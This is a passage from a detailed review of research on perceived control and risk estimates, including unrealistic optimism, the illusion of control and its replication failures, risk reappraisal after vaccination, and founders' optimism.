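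Studies 4 and 5 used real money. Participants on a London campus estimated the chance of drawing a red counter at least once in four draws, with replacement, from a bag of six counters. Some stood to lose £5 if they drew red. The 200 people in Study 4 again gave higher estimates when a loss was at stake (46% against 37%), whoever was playing. In Study 5, with 189 usable participants, this effect disappeared, but people who could lose their own money gave higher estimates than people judging someone else's loss. Neither study found optimism.

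The higher estimates for severe outcomes were sometimes more accurate. The true chance of drawing the red counter is about 52%, so in Study 4 the people considering a loss were closer to the truth than the other participants. In the dice game, however, the average estimate was 23%, while the true chance is 13%.

These four studies are cleaner than the questionnaires, but they left out most of what makes a sense of control plausible. Being careful does not help anyone choose an uncontaminated bed. Rolling a die or drawing a counter oneself gives at most token control and did not lower the estimates of risk, but a driver's skill or a smoker's plan to quit still might.

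### Egocentrism

Another explanation is that people are mistaken because they think mainly about themselves when comparing themselves with others, not because of wishful thinking. *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism* (Chambers, Windschitl and Suls, 2003) gives the example of being falsely accused of a serious crime. A person considers how unlikely this is to happen to her and concludes that she is at less risk than others, without fully considering that it is just as unlikely to happen to them.

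One study tested the idea by changing how common an event would be while keeping the event the same. Fifty-two University of Iowa students rated their chances of 16 events over a short or a long period, such as buying their dream home within 6 years or within 32. On a scale from −4 to +4, the mean was −0.64 for short periods and 0.66 for long ones. For undesirable events alone, it rose from −1.21 to −0.13, so the optimism nearly disappeared. A separate group of 20 students thought they had, if anything, slightly more control over the longer periods. More control should have made people more optimistic about the bad events, so it cannot explain why they became less optimistic.

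This could also explain why people in the British COVID-19 survey were optimistic about avoiding infection for a month but not for a year. Everyone was more likely to be infected over a year. If respondents thought mostly about their own chances, the longer period would have made them feel more at risk than other people.

Applied to control, egocentrism is close to Weinstein's explanation that people remember their own precautions and forget everyone else's. Harris and colleagues reply that some of this is rational, because people who take no precautions raise the average risk, and those who do take them are right to place themselves below it. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to show that people give others less weight than accuracy requires. Harris and colleagues know of no such demonstration in research on optimism, but they acknowledge one from a nearby field. Windschitl and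 others found in 2008 that some egocentrism can help people predict who will win a two-person contest, but that participants were typically more egocentric than was helpful.

Other evidence for egocentrism is weaker than it looks. People's comparative answers often follow their estimates of their own risk more closely than their estimates of the average person's. But Harris and colleagues show that dividing the first estimate by the second can produce the same pattern, even though this gives both estimates their full weight.

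### Replies and comparisons with actual risk

The basic pattern is robust. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that in 2020 Chan and Feldman successfully repeated Weinstein's 1984 study, though with a weaker effect. But a replication that uses the same questions repeats any flaw in them, so it cannot show what causes the pattern.

Shepperd, Weinstein and two colleagues defended the research in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that the criticisms apply mainly to unrealistic optimism that researchers infer from a group's comparative answers, and that even there the problems are smaller than they seem. Harris and colleagues agree that the criticisms are limited in this way, but reply that most of the research is of this kind. Hahn and Harris also say that Shepperd and colleagues confused base rate regression with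 a different statistical effect. Shepperd and colleagues are right that the artefacts cannot explain an error that researchers find by checking estimates against the facts.

Such checks give them only partial support. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite three studies that compared estimates with actual risks and conclude that people overestimate other people's risk more than they underestimate their own. That fits base rate regression rather well. It also means a sense of control could sometimes make an estimate more accurate. In the family history example, people put their own risk at 9.3% on average when it was 6%, so anything that lowered their estimates by a few points would have made them more accurate.

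Another group of defenders relies on how people respond to new information. In the belief update task, which Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced in 2011, participants estimate their own risk of a misfortune, learn how common it is and then estimate again. They usually revise their estimates more when the figure is better than their own than when it is worse. Hahn and Harris object that this method misclassifies good and bad news. For example, a woman may know that about 40% of people get cancer, but put her own risk at 25% because none of her relatives had it. When she hears the 40% figure, the researcher counts it as bad news and expects her to raise her estimate, but she is right not to, because she already knew the figure.

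Shah and colleagues added good events to the task and found pessimistic updating, as would be expected if the optimistic bias were a statistical artefact. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, point out that in those experiments the disappointing figures for good events were about 14 points from participants' estimates, while the encouraging ones were about 7 points away. People revise more after a bigger surprise, so this difference alone could have made them look pessimistic. With more evenly matched figures and 51 participants, Marks and Baines found optimistic updating again. So did Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people's revisions with those of simulated Bayesian reasoners and found the bias only in the people.

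The dispute has continued over neutral events, which should produce no bias if wishes are the cause. Burton and colleagues reported a bias for such events in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* failed to replicate it. The defenders have answered some of the objections, and wishful thinking may well affect how people revise their estimates. But these experiments compare good news with bad news, not more control with less, so the role of control would remain open even if the defenders were entirely right.

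### Designs that could show an error

A correlation across hazards between perceived control and optimism cannot show that feeling in control makes people misjudge their risk, because controllable hazards are the ones on which people have good reason to differ. Correlations across people have the same weakness, since those with more control may really be safer. This applies even to correlations with people's estimates of their own risk, which are harder to explain as an effect of the answer scale.

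Comparing people with similar risks makes it a little easier to tell whether optimism is a bias. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* defines unrealistic optimism by comparison with others in the same risk category, so a smoker would compare herself with other smokers. Her answer could then no longer reflect the difference between smoking and not smoking, though it could still reflect how many cigarettes she smokes.

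Random assignment deals with this problem because it gives two groups the same actual risk on average. If a treatment changes neither the risk nor people's information about it, and the groups' estimates of their own risk still differ, at least one group must be wrong. In *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception*, Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) compared people planning how to carry out a decision (an implemental mindset) with people still weighing one up (a deliberative mindset). The planners were more optimistic about their own risks relative to other people's, and the difference depended on how controllable the risks seemed. This is better evidence of influence than a correlation, but the experiment varied mindset rather than the sense of control, and it does not show which group was more accurate.

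Researchers also need an outside standard to identify which group is mistaken. Doğan's driving study used accident records as that standard, but it did not experimentally vary the drivers' illusion of control. The experiment in which women in the US Marines reviewed their contraceptive use came closest to doing both. The review made their risk estimates too low, and neither a short answer scale nor real differences between the groups easily explains this. However, the experiment changed how much the women thought about their precautions, which may not be the same as changing how much control they felt they had.

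## The illusion of control

A player who thinks she can influence a fair lottery is mistaken. In a game of chance, researchers can make players feel more in control without changing their chances of winning, which is harder to do with illness and accidents. The psychologist Ellen Langer reported six experiments of this kind in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which gave the phenomenon its name.

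Langer expected people to become overconfident when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. Players do better in a game of skill when they face a weak opponent, make their own choices and have practised. None of this helps in a game of chance, but players might react as if it did.

The first experiment tested the effect of competition. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes how 36 men each drew cards against a rival who was secretly working with the experimenter. The higher card won, and the men could bet up to 25 cents on each of four rounds. Some faced a well-dressed, confident rival, and others a shy, awkward one with a nervous twitch and a jacket too small for him. The men bet more against the awkward rival, although he was just as likely to draw a high card.

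*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the second experiment, in which office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and another 26 received a card matched to one that somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

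Langer tested the effect of familiarity using lottery tickets that showed either letters of the alphabet or strange symbols. People whose tickets showed letters were less willing to exchange them for tickets in a lottery with better odds. Active involvement had a similar effect. Some participants learned the three digits of their ticket one at a time over three days, while others learned them all at once. When Langer offered them a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second.

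### What prices and bets measure

Langer defined the illusion of control as expecting a higher chance of success than the facts justify. Selling prices and refusals to swap don't measure that expectation directly. If the office workers had thought only about the prize money, their prices would mean that people who chose a ticket thought it more than four times as likely to win as people who were given one did. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two simpler reasons for the high prices. People who chose a ticket may have picked one showing a player they liked, and they may have expected to bitterly regret selling it if it won.

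Clark and Wohl add that people may value a win more if they feel they caused it, or may be attached to a ticket because they own it and paid for it. But both groups owned their tickets, so ownership explains the difference only if choosing a ticket makes people more attached to it.

Bets have a similar problem. In the experiments in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, people could bet on their own performance or on a random draw. Because they liked being in control, participants reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs. This deliberate overreporting accounted for at least 68% of what would usually be counted as overconfidence.

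Langer and Roth came closer to measuring a probability in a companion study, also from 1975. They asked students to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right 15 times. Some students had most of their successes early, some had most of them late, and the rest had them spread evenly. The students then forecast how many of the next 100 tosses they would predict correctly. Those with early successes said 54, those with late successes said 49, and the rest said 51.

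Presson objects that Langer and Roth compared the groups with one another but not with 50, the number expected by chance. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980, the early winners' forecasts did not differ reliably from 50, while the early losers' were too low. The gap between the groups therefore came from the losers' excessive pessimism, which is almost the opposite of an illusion of control.

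### Two meta-analyses

Presson and Benassi combined the results of this research in a 1996 meta-analysis. Experiments that asked people directly how much control they had found smaller effects than those that inferred their sense of control from forecasts or from a willingness to trade a lottery ticket. In one experiment, participants tried to make a die land on a chosen colour by concentrating on it, and the experimental conditions affected their confidence more than their ratings of their control. Presson suggests that asking people about control may remind them that the game depends on chance.

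Stefan and David's later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found a mean effect of .62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from .49 to .75. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person in the condition meant to create the illusion scores higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition.

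It is less clear what she scores higher on. Stefan and David deliberately included different conceptions of the illusion and warn that measures this varied may reflect different phenomena. Presson's own data support the warning. In his first study, 91 students forecast coin tosses, tried to influence a die with their minds and judged whether pressing a key turned on a light. Students who gave high forecasts for the coins also tended to claim more success and more control with the die (correlations of .37 and .21). But overestimating the effect of the key was almost uncorrelated with any of these answers (.04 to .08).

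The .62 is therefore a poor guide to how much a sense of control lowers an estimate of danger. The forecasts are the closest to such an estimate, since a student who expects 54 correct predictions out of 100 also expects 46 wrong ones. A ticket's price reflects both the chance of winning and how much the person likes the ticket, and a control rating measures perceived influence rather than likelihood. Most of the experiments Presson described also involved winning small prizes or guessing correctly, not avoiding harm.

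### How the illusion could form

One explanation is that people judge their control with a rule of thumb, which the psychologist Suzanne Thompson calls the control heuristic in *Illusions of Control* (1999). People conclude that they had control over an outcome if they intended it and can see a connection between it and their action.

Clark and Wohl mention a lift whose "door close" button has been disconnected. A woman who is late for a meeting might press it and see the doors close a few seconds later. She intended this to happen and it followed her action, so by the control heuristic she caused it. The heuristic works well with most buttons, but it fails here because it doesn't account for whether the doors would have closed anyway.

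According to Thompson, the illusion is especially likely when people are personally involved, know in advance which outcome they want and concentrate on success. Each of these conditions makes it easier to notice an intention or a connection. But one could say the same of many other conditions, so this is only a weak test of the heuristic.

Researchers who study contingency learning, meaning how people learn what their actions cause, explain the same mistake by counting. In Presson's key-and-light task, each student had 40 trials and could press the key or leave it alone on each. The equipment turned on the light with a probability of 75% in either case. Suppose a student presses on 32 trials and the light comes on exactly as often as expected:

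| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Share of trials with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the key (32 trials) | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Leaves it alone (8 trials) | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The contingency is the chance of the outcome with the action minus its chance without it. Here it is 24/32 − 6/8 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the key does nothing. But the student has seen the light follow a press 24 times, and these coincidences are easier to notice than the six times the light came on without one.

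Another student presses on only eight trials. This swaps the rows of the table, and the contingency is still 0. But she sees only six coincidences between pressing and the light, so if she judges by coincidences she will feel much less in control. How often the light comes on matters too. If it came on only 25% of the time, the student who pressed 32 times would see eight coincidences instead of 24. A person who presses on every trial can't find out what happens when she doesn't press.

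Presson's students behaved roughly as this account predicts. Those who pressed the key more often also overestimated its effect more, with a correlation of .32. The causation could partly run in the other direction, since someone who believes the key works has a reason to keep pressing it.

In 1996, Helena Matute reported stronger evidence from an experiment in which people tried to stop unpleasant noises that they could not control. Most of those left to themselves acted at nearly every opportunity and came to believe they had control. Matute told others to find out how much control they had by acting on only about half of the trials, and they judged it much more accurately. These instructions changed both how often people acted and how they thought about the task, so either change could have reduced the illusion.

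In 2011 Blanco, Matute and Vadillo tested whether the illusion depends more on how often people act or on the results they happen to see. People who act often might, by luck, see slightly different results from people who act rarely. But how often participants acted predicted their judgments better than the contingency they had actually experienced between acting and the outcome. A year later, the same team found that more depressed participants had a weaker illusion largely because they acted less. This may be why Thompson lists depressive mood among the influences on the illusion.

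People in these experiments misjudge their influence, but they can do so without misjudging the overall probability. The student in the table wrongly thinks that the light would come on less often if she stopped pressing, but she can know that it comes on 75% of the time. Similarly, a campaigner might credit her campaign with a law that would have passed anyway and still estimate the remaining danger correctly.

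### The case against an effect of choice

Doubts about Langer's lottery result go back to at least 1995. Gelman (2015), in *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes an article from that year by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who tried four times to reproduce findings by Langer and by another team, and failed each time. They found no published replication of Langer's ticket-choice experiment in the literature on social psychology and decision-making, and they suspected that a few positive reports might stand out from "a sea of unreported failures to replicate". They also allowed that the effect might exist but be highly volatile. A commenter on Gelman's post objected that the sample was only 23 people. Failures in samples that small would be weak evidence against a modest effect.

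Other researchers had similar trouble. Clark and Wohl describe how Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting with coins and dice. Filippin and Crosetto's *Click'n'Roll* (2016) tested two kinds of illusory control with real incentives and found no sign of either. By contrast, Wohl and Enzle's *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reported that having a choice made people feel luckier and more likely to win.

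Klusowski and colleagues ran the largest test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. They expected the effect to be robust when they began, and they registered their analysis plans in advance, which kept them from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. In the first experiment, people played a lottery with three numbers from 1 to 6, which they either chose or received at random. They then rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.49 for those who chose their numbers and 5.45 for the others.

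Further experiments measured confidence and bets, made the odds harder to work out and, in two cases, replaced the lottery with identical-looking chocolates. Choice made no reliable difference in any of the first nine experiments, which were large enough to detect an effect of the usual size. Their 95% intervals for the effect of choice all ended at .35 or lower, while the interval in Stefan and David's meta-analysis begins at .49. The intervals are not strictly comparable, because the meta-analysis included causes other than choice.

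To check whether the questions were too crude to detect a change in how likely people felt they were to win, Klusowski and colleagues gave some participants a choice that mattered. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, those who could choose bet 25 cents and the others 20 cents, so bets evidently responded to real control.

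After 11 experiments, the researchers asked for percentages. Participants saw a row of identical boxes, one of which held a $1 prize, and estimated the chance that it was in theirs. This time there was a gap:

| Number of boxes | Estimate for a chosen box | Estimate for an assigned box |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| Three | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| Four | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Three, with a reminder that the odds were equal | 35.7% | 33.7% |

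These differences are statistically significant, but they come from a small minority. Between 76% and 85% of participants in each experiment estimated their own box's chance of winning exactly right. In the last experiment, the researchers also asked some people simply whether their box was more, equally or less likely to win than the others, and choosing the box made no difference to their answers.

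Klusowski and colleagues attribute the gap to beliefs people held before they chose. Suppose that 75 people in 100 think three boxes are equally likely to win, while the other 25 wrongly think the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone chooses a box, those 25 take the middle one and estimate their chance at 50%, so the group's average estimate is 37.5%. If the boxes are assigned at random, only about a third of the 25 get the middle box, and the average is 33.3%. A researcher would find a gap of about four points even though choosing had changed nobody's beliefs.

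The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some participants for estimates before they had a box. At that stage, 33% of them in one experiment and 26% in the other already wrongly thought the boxes unequal. If choosing created the illusion, people's estimate for the box they considered most likely to win should have been highest after they had chosen, but choosing did not raise it in either experiment. In the first, the average estimate was 39.9% before anyone had a box, 38.4% after a choice and 39.7% after a random assignment. In the second, the figures were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%.

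Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and reached the same conclusion. About 22% believed the boxes had unequal chances after choosing one, 22% after being assigned one and 21% beforehand. The results were 50 times more probable if choosing a box and being assigned one had the same effect on these beliefs than if their effects differed. The study counted how many people held false beliefs, so it could have missed an effect of choosing on the strength of existing beliefs. But Klusowski and colleagues had measured the size of the estimates and found that choosing did not strengthen them.

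Monson and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about fate, astrology and unlucky numbers. People with more superstitious beliefs were much more likely to think the boxes were unequal. They also gave higher estimates for the box they ended up with, and the evidence for this was strongest among those who had chosen it themselves. This fits the idea that people who can choose take the box they already believe in.

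Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they ask whether Klusowski and colleagues have refuted a straw man. Lottery players often pick birthdays because the numbers feel special, and Langer treated choice as only one of several things that could contribute to a belief that a game involves more than chance. This is a fair defence of the broader idea, but Clark and Wohl concede the claim that made the ticket experiment famous, since a belief that exists before the choice cannot be an effect of choosing.

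### People who really have control

Another limitation of most of these experiments is that people have no control at all, so their estimates can only be correct or too high. If nine people correctly say they have 0% control and one says 20%, the average is 2%. The group then seems to have an illusion of control, because no one can answer below 0% to offset the one mistake.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied people who had control. They concluded that people simply judge their control imperfectly, and tend to underestimate it when they have a great deal. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment in which participants tried to change the colour of a screen by clicking a mouse. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time and underestimated it when it worked 85%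 of the time.

People whose clicks always worked judged their control accurately. If errors were equally common at both ends of the scale, these people should have underestimated their control, because their estimates could not go above 100%. Perhaps a button that never fails is easy to recognise. Or perhaps people do have some real tendency to overestimate low control, in addition to the effect of the scale.

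There is reason to be cautious about the 2011 paper's data. Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a project by six of Francesca Gino's collaborators, that Gino handled all of the paper's data files. According to the project, Harvard University placed her on leave in 2023 and asked for the retraction of four other articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing. Moore also reports a new, preregistered replication of the second of the paper's three studies, which largely reproduced the original results, so the conclusion about high control no longer depends entirely on the original data.

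If this account is right, the error a person makes depends on how much influence she really has. Someone with almost none will probably think she has more, and someone with a lot may think she has less. A general warning that people overrate their control would worsen the judgment of someone who already underrates hers.

### Which findings have held up

The mistake in the key-and-light task has the best evidence. People who act often when the outcome they want is common anyway tend to overestimate how much they contribute to it. Several experiments support this, and there is a plausible explanation for it. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which people with gambling problems watched a series of patients and overestimated how well a fictitious medicine worked, so people can make the mistake outside games, and even about actions that aren't their own.

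*Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated Langer and Roth's coin-tossing experiment online with 289 people and also found an effect of early success, though a weaker one. Early winners expected to predict about 5.7 more of the next 100 tosses than early losers, and about 4.5 more than people whose wins came evenly. Neither difference was significant by the strict standard the researchers had set for individual questions. When they combined all five questions, which they had not planned to do, early winners scored clearly higher than both other groups.

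Memory could explain much of this. The early winners recalled 1.5 more correct predictions in 30 tosses than the early losers did, although everyone had made 15. That equals about 5 in 100, nearly the whole difference between the two groups' forecasts. They may have extrapolated from a misremembered record, without any particular belief that they could control or foresee a coin toss. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro warn in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* that answers to such questions can reflect things other than a belief in control.

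It is still unclear whether competition, familiarity and active involvement create an illusion of control. Neither Klusowski and colleagues nor Monson and colleagues tested them, and the original experiments relied mainly on bets, trades and ratings of confidence. Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens concluded in 2009 that active involvement made people take more risks in a gambling game, but not because of illusory control. If so, risk-taking may not be a reliable sign of the illusion.

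A false sense of control can also reduce fear. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial that they wrongly believed could lower the amount of gas. These patients had fewer symptoms of panic and felt less anxious than the others. They may have felt calmer without thinking an attack was less likely.

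## How taking part and taking action change an estimate

Langer's players could not change the draw, but people who act against a real danger often reduce it. An estimate that falls after someone gets involved may therefore well be right, and asking people once is not enough to find out why it fell.

### Risk reappraisal

The clearest study of risk reappraisal concerns a vaccine against Lyme disease, an infection that ticks spread. For *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004) telephoned homeowners in three north-eastern US counties where the disease was common, first in spring 1999, soon after the vaccine became available, and again in autumn 2000. At the first interview, all 745 people who completed both had heard of the vaccine and none had received it. By the second, 46 had received at least one of the three injections.

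The study separated three ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that worry may lead people to take a precaution. The second, called risk reappraisal, is that taking the precaution may lead them to lower their estimate of the risk. The third is that, at any given time, people who have taken the precaution may correctly think they are safer than people who haven't. A survey taken at one time can test only the third idea, but researchers often use such surveys to decide whether worry leads to action.

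Suppose that 100 people put their risk of a disease at 40% and another 100 put theirs at 10%. Half of the worried people get vaccinated, and none of the others do. If everyone believes that the vaccine removes 80% of the risk, the 50 vaccinated people now put their risk at 8%. The 150 unvaccinated people put theirs at 20% on average, since 50 of them still say 40% and 100 say 10%. A researcher who first surveys them at this point will find that vaccinated people are less worried, and may wrongly conclude that worry puts people off vaccination.

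If people thought the vaccine removed only half of the risk, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups would both average 20%, and the researcher would find no link. If they thought it removed a quarter, the vaccinated group would average 30% and look more worried than the unvaccinated group, so nobody would guess that vaccination had lowered their estimates. In every version, worry led people to get vaccinated, which then lowered their estimates.

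Weinstein, Rothman and Nicolich warned about this problem in 1998. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) reviewed 34 studies of adult vaccination in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*. They also argue that the link between perceived risk and behaviour often looks weak partly because of poor measurement and analysis.

Interviewing people twice solves most of the problem, because it shows what they thought before they acted. Among homeowners who first said they were likely to get Lyme disease, 10% later got vaccinated, compared with 2% of those who said it was unlikely. At the second interview, 22% of the vaccinated people still thought infection likely, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. These percentages imply that roughly 85% of the vaccinated people had called infection likely at the start, as had about half of the others. The vaccinated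 group's estimates therefore fell much further, and the difference was highly significant.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people's answers vary from day to day and a group that starts with unusually high estimates usually moves back towards the average. But this effect alone would have left the vaccinated people at or above everyone else's level, and they ended well below it.

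The comparison with people who had not acted is needed because researchers can't assume that estimates would otherwise have stayed the same. In *Are Comparative Risk Judgments Consistent Across Time and Events?*, Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega looked at how students in Los Angeles rated their chances of ten misfortunes in the weeks after an earthquake. The average correlation between a student's ten ratings and the same student's ratings two weeks later was .72, and after six weeks it was .65, so the students evidently kept their risks in roughly the same order. However, a student who lowered all ten ratings by one point would still have a perfect correlation, so these figures don't show whether ratings rose or fell overall.

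The wording of the Lyme disease question also matters. At the first interview, everyone had to assume that they would not get the vaccine. At the second, the interviewers dropped this condition for people who had received it. A woman who believed all along that she would probably catch the disease without the vaccine but not with it would have answered "likely" and then "unlikely" without changing her mind. Similarly, the engineer who answers 40% assuming no further safety work and later 25% assuming plenty of it need not have changed their mind.

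Brewer and colleagues had a good reason to specify the condition. They describe two women who both call their risk low, one because she plans to use tick repellent and the other because she doesn't know that there are infected ticks in her neighbourhood. Only a question that mentions behaviour can tell the two apart. But the result is that the fall in this study is largely what a well-informed person ought to report. The vaccine was about 80% effective, and answers of "likely" or "unlikely" cannot show whether people lowered their estimates by 80%, by less or by too much. Nor did the researchers decide who got vaccinated, so something else that distinguished the two groups could have contributed. (SmithKline Beecham, the vaccine's manufacturer, supported the study with a grant.)

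Risk reappraisal should follow only actions that people believe reduce the risk, which makes it easier to recognise. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray, which can detect lung cancer but does nothing to prevent it. If having an X-ray made people think they were less likely to get lung cancer, even before they knew the result, some other process would have to be responsible.

### Stopping after one precaution

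The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people who worry about a danger tend to take one precaution and then stop, even when further precautions would help. She calls this the single-action bias and suggests that the first action relieves the worry that would have prompted the next. Among farmers studied in Argentina, for example, those who could store grain on their farms were less likely to use irrigation or crop insurance.

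This is weak evidence that acting makes people feel too safe. A farmer with a full grain store can survive a bad harvest more easily, so he has less reason to pay for insurance. He may also have spent money on the store that he would have needed for irrigation. Counting farmers' precautions also does not show how likely they thought a bad harvest was before or after they built the store. A direct test would help randomly chosen farmers take one precaution, then measure their worry, their estimates and what they did next.

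The single-action bias resembles risk compensation, which Brewer, Cuite and colleagues (2007) investigated in *Risk Compensation and Vaccination* with data from the same vaccine. According to the risk compensation hypothesis, vaccination lowers people's estimates of their risk, and they then relax their other precautions. Some people feared, for example, that vaccinating young women against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, would make them less careful. The single-action bias requires only that worry fades, not that the estimate falls, so a farmer could stop after one precaution while still thinking a bad harvest just as likely as before.

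### Founders and their own businesses

People who take part in a project may rate its chances of success higher than those of other people's projects. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two thirds of them by starting a firm and most of the rest by buying one. The owners estimated the odds of their own business succeeding, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

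| | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners giving odds of at least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| Owners giving odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only 5% thought their own prospects worse than those of similar businesses, while 68% thought them better.

Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, which makes an average of 8.1 look far too high. But a business that changes hands at a good price is a success for the owner who sold it, and the survey did not define success or specify a period. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is harder to dismiss, because the statistical effects that Harris and Hahn describe would, if anything, make people look pessimistic about a good outcome that most of them will not achieve.

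The closure of weaker firms doesn't explain the owners' optimism. The typical business in the survey was a year old, so the weakest firms might already have closed, leaving owners who were right to be confident. But then owners who had lasted longer should have been more confident, and those who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more. Good preparation doesn't explain the optimism either. Cooper and colleagues found that nine characteristics linked to success in earlier research, such as education, experience and starting capital, together accounted for about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves and 2% of the variation in the gap.

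Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. They also cite research showing that entrepreneurs tend to believe they control their own destinies. This would link the founders' optimism to perceived control, but the survey did not measure how much control they felt.

Another, simpler possibility is a selection effect, in which optimists may be more likely than pessimists to start businesses. The survey could not rule this out because it reached people only after they had committed themselves. The lack of any trend in optimism over the first months fits both selection and a burst of bolstering at the moment of decision, but it fits less well with optimism building up as people spend time on a project.

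Later research makes selection more plausible. *I think I can, I think I can*, which used population surveys from 18 countries, found that the best predictor of whether someone was starting a business was whether they believed they had the skills, knowledge and ability to do it. These surveys, too, took place after the decision, so some people may have gained their confidence by starting. The study also found that new firms tended to have lower chances of survival in countries with more confident entrepreneurs. This is a comparison between countries, so it doesn't show that the most confident founders within a country were the most likely to fail.

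Someone working to prevent a catastrophe may have too much faith in her own project, but this lowers her estimate of the risk only if she also thinks a lot depends on that project. For example, a researcher could give her own technique for controlling AI an 8-in-10 chance of working and similar techniques a 6-in-10 chance, and still expect the companies that matter to ignore all of them.

### One's own choice as a sign of what others will do

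A campaigner can become too hopeful by treating her decision to join as a sign that many others will join, even if she doesn't overrate her own contribution. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even when the actions cannot cause it.

In one experiment, 38 students held a forearm in very cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life, and others that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction linked to a long life, although keeping an arm in cold water does not make anyone live longer.

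In the other experiment, students imagined an election in which they supported one of the parties. Some read that the result would depend on how many of each party's committed supporters voted, while the rest read that it would depend on voters who belonged to neither side. A single vote counted the same in both versions, but students were more willing to vote when committed supporters would decide the result, because they could then think that if they voted, people like them would too. Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion. It could lead a campaigner to expect victory, and therefore less danger, by strengthening their belief in collective efficacy without increasing their perceived personal control. However, the experiment was mainly about willingness to vote, so applying it to estimates of danger is an extrapolation.

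Inferring what others will do from one's own reaction is sometimes sound. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of people like her will join a campaign. She gives the campaign a 20% chance of winning if 10% join and a 60% chance if 30% do, so her overall estimate is 40%. She then hears the campaign's case and, somewhat to her surprise, wants to join. This reaction is three times as probable if 30% of people like her join as if 10% do. By Bayes' theorem, she should now give the 30% figure a probability of 75%. Her estimate of the campaign's chance of winning rises to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

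Her reasoning works because she didn't know in advance how she would react and she assumes that others will react for the same reasons. If she joined because an old friend runs the campaign, her decision is weak evidence of what strangers will do. If she has already watched 100 similar people make up their minds, her own decision adds almost no information. And if she joins in order to feel that others will, her choice is no longer good evidence, because it no longer reflects how people like her respond to the campaign's arguments.

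Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this last mistake as confusing an intervention with an observation. A person who deliberately changes her behaviour has intervened, but she can treat the change as something she just noticed about herself and draw a flattering conclusion from it. They propose that she can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow both readings. People seldom know exactly why they joined a movement, so decisions to join are probably vague in this way.

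A campaigner may also expect to win because nearly everyone she talks to is on her side. In the 1980 American presidential election, people greatly overestimated the chances of the candidate they supported. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could spending time mostly with fellow supporters.

### Anxiety

Taking action could lower people's estimates of risk by calming them, even if they feel no more in control than before. This would happen only if anxiety raises estimates, and several studies of students provide evidence on whether it does.

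The study by Butler and Mathews, in which anxiety and risk estimates both peaked the day before an exam, also included students who had no exam to take. Just before the exam, the exam takers rated their own chance of doing badly higher than the comparison group rated theirs, but the two groups gave similar estimates for other people. Students became less optimistic only about events on which they expected news, so fear of one thing apparently did not make everything else look more dangerous.

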